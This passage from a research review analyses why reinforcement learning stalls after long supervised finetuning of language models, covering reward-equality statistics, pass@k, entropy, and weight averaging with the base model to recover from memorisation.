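and the chance that all the rewards are equal is pᵍ + (1 − p)ᵍ. With eight samples, 19% of groups have equal rewards at the 5.8-epoch checkpoint's initial success rate of 18.7%. The share reaches one half when the success rate falls to 8.3%, and it is 85% at a success rate of 2.0%.

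This explains why a model with a very low success rate doesn't improve, but not why its success rate fell. The 5.8-epoch model began RL well above the 8.3% threshold, so at first most groups should still have given it something to learn from, and making samples more alike doesn't by itself make fewer of them correct.

The numbers at the low point don't look like narrowing either. The model seems to have become bad at almost all the problems. With a success rate of 2.0%, pass@10 can be at most 0.183, and only if every problem has the same success rate. The measured value was 0.176. A model that had settled on one answer per problem would solve a few problems nearly every time and have a much lower pass@10.

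Other details weaken the link between entropy and variety. Aphale and Liu measured entropy only at the first token of the response. Before RL, pass@10 rose with longer SFT and pass@64 fell by only 3.5 points, so the checkpoints had lost little coverage. The size of the stall is also uncertain. In a separate evaluation with 128 samples per problem, pass@10 after RL was 0.597 for the one-epoch checkpoint and 0.553 for the 5.8-epoch one, a much smaller gap than in the scores recorded during training.

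A second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, did not stall. Longer SFT reduced its entropy from 0.399 to 0.185 nats, but it started RL with success rates between 35% and 41%, and RL slightly improved pass@10 at every checkpoint. This fits the formula, which depends on success rate but not on entropy.

Aphale and Liu tried a KL penalty on the 5.8-epoch Qwen checkpoint, but in a single run it lowered the best pass@10 from 0.527 to 0.461. They also tried label smoothing, which trains the model to spread a little probability evenly over the whole vocabulary, but the best pass@10 during RL was only 0.214. Like a high temperature, label smoothing adds probability to bad tokens as well as good ones.

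### Recovery after memorisation

A model that has come close to memorising its training texts can still respond to RL if its developers first mix its weights with older ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, finetuned EvoLM-4B on mathematics for 32 epochs. Between epochs 2 and 32, its training loss fell from 0.111 to 0.002 and its entropy from 0.184 to 0.024 nats. If the loss is an average per token, the 32-epoch model gives a 500-token training trace a total probability of about 0.37. It would then have memorised many of its training traces in the strictest sense, reproducing them word for word.

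The 32-epoch model gained less from RL than the two-epoch model. Liu and colleagues then averaged its parameters equally with the base model's. They also tried restoring the base model's values for a small set of neurons, those that contributed most to the 32-epoch model's overconfident predictions. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before RL | After RL |
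|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs of SFT | 10.8% | 20.0% |
| 32 epochs of SFT | 11.8% | 17.5% |
| 32 epochs, averaged with base model | – | 19.3% |
| 32 epochs, averaged, with neurons reset | 8.1% | 19.7% |

The full treatment lowered accuracy before RL from 11.8% to 8.1%, so it removed part of what SFT had taught, but it restored most of the gain from RL. Averaging alone accounted for most of the benefit. The differences are only about two points, and the scores after RL measure accuracy on a single try, not variety.

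Even so, the experiment shows why recovery through weight averaging doesn't rule out memorisation. The base model's parameters predate training on the texts, so mixing them in can weaken what the model has memorised. Dang and colleagues' early checkpoint had seen its training data only once, so mixing it in could have the same effect. Their result fits sharpening, but also a late checkpoint that had memorised its traces and kept few alternatives of its own.

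The first-token experiment's result is harder to explain if the alternatives are gone, because the experiment adds nothing to the late checkpoint. The result fits sharpening, a learned commitment at choice points, and a milder form of memorisation in which the model has memorised how its training solutions begin but can still carry out other solutions.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by forcing a late checkpoint to start its solutions with methods that its training traces never use. If it completed these solutions as well as the base model does, SFT would have changed only which method the model chooses. If it failed or returned to the method in its traces, the model would have lost some of the alternatives in practice. Repeating the test on averaged models would show how much of their variety comes from the early checkpoint.
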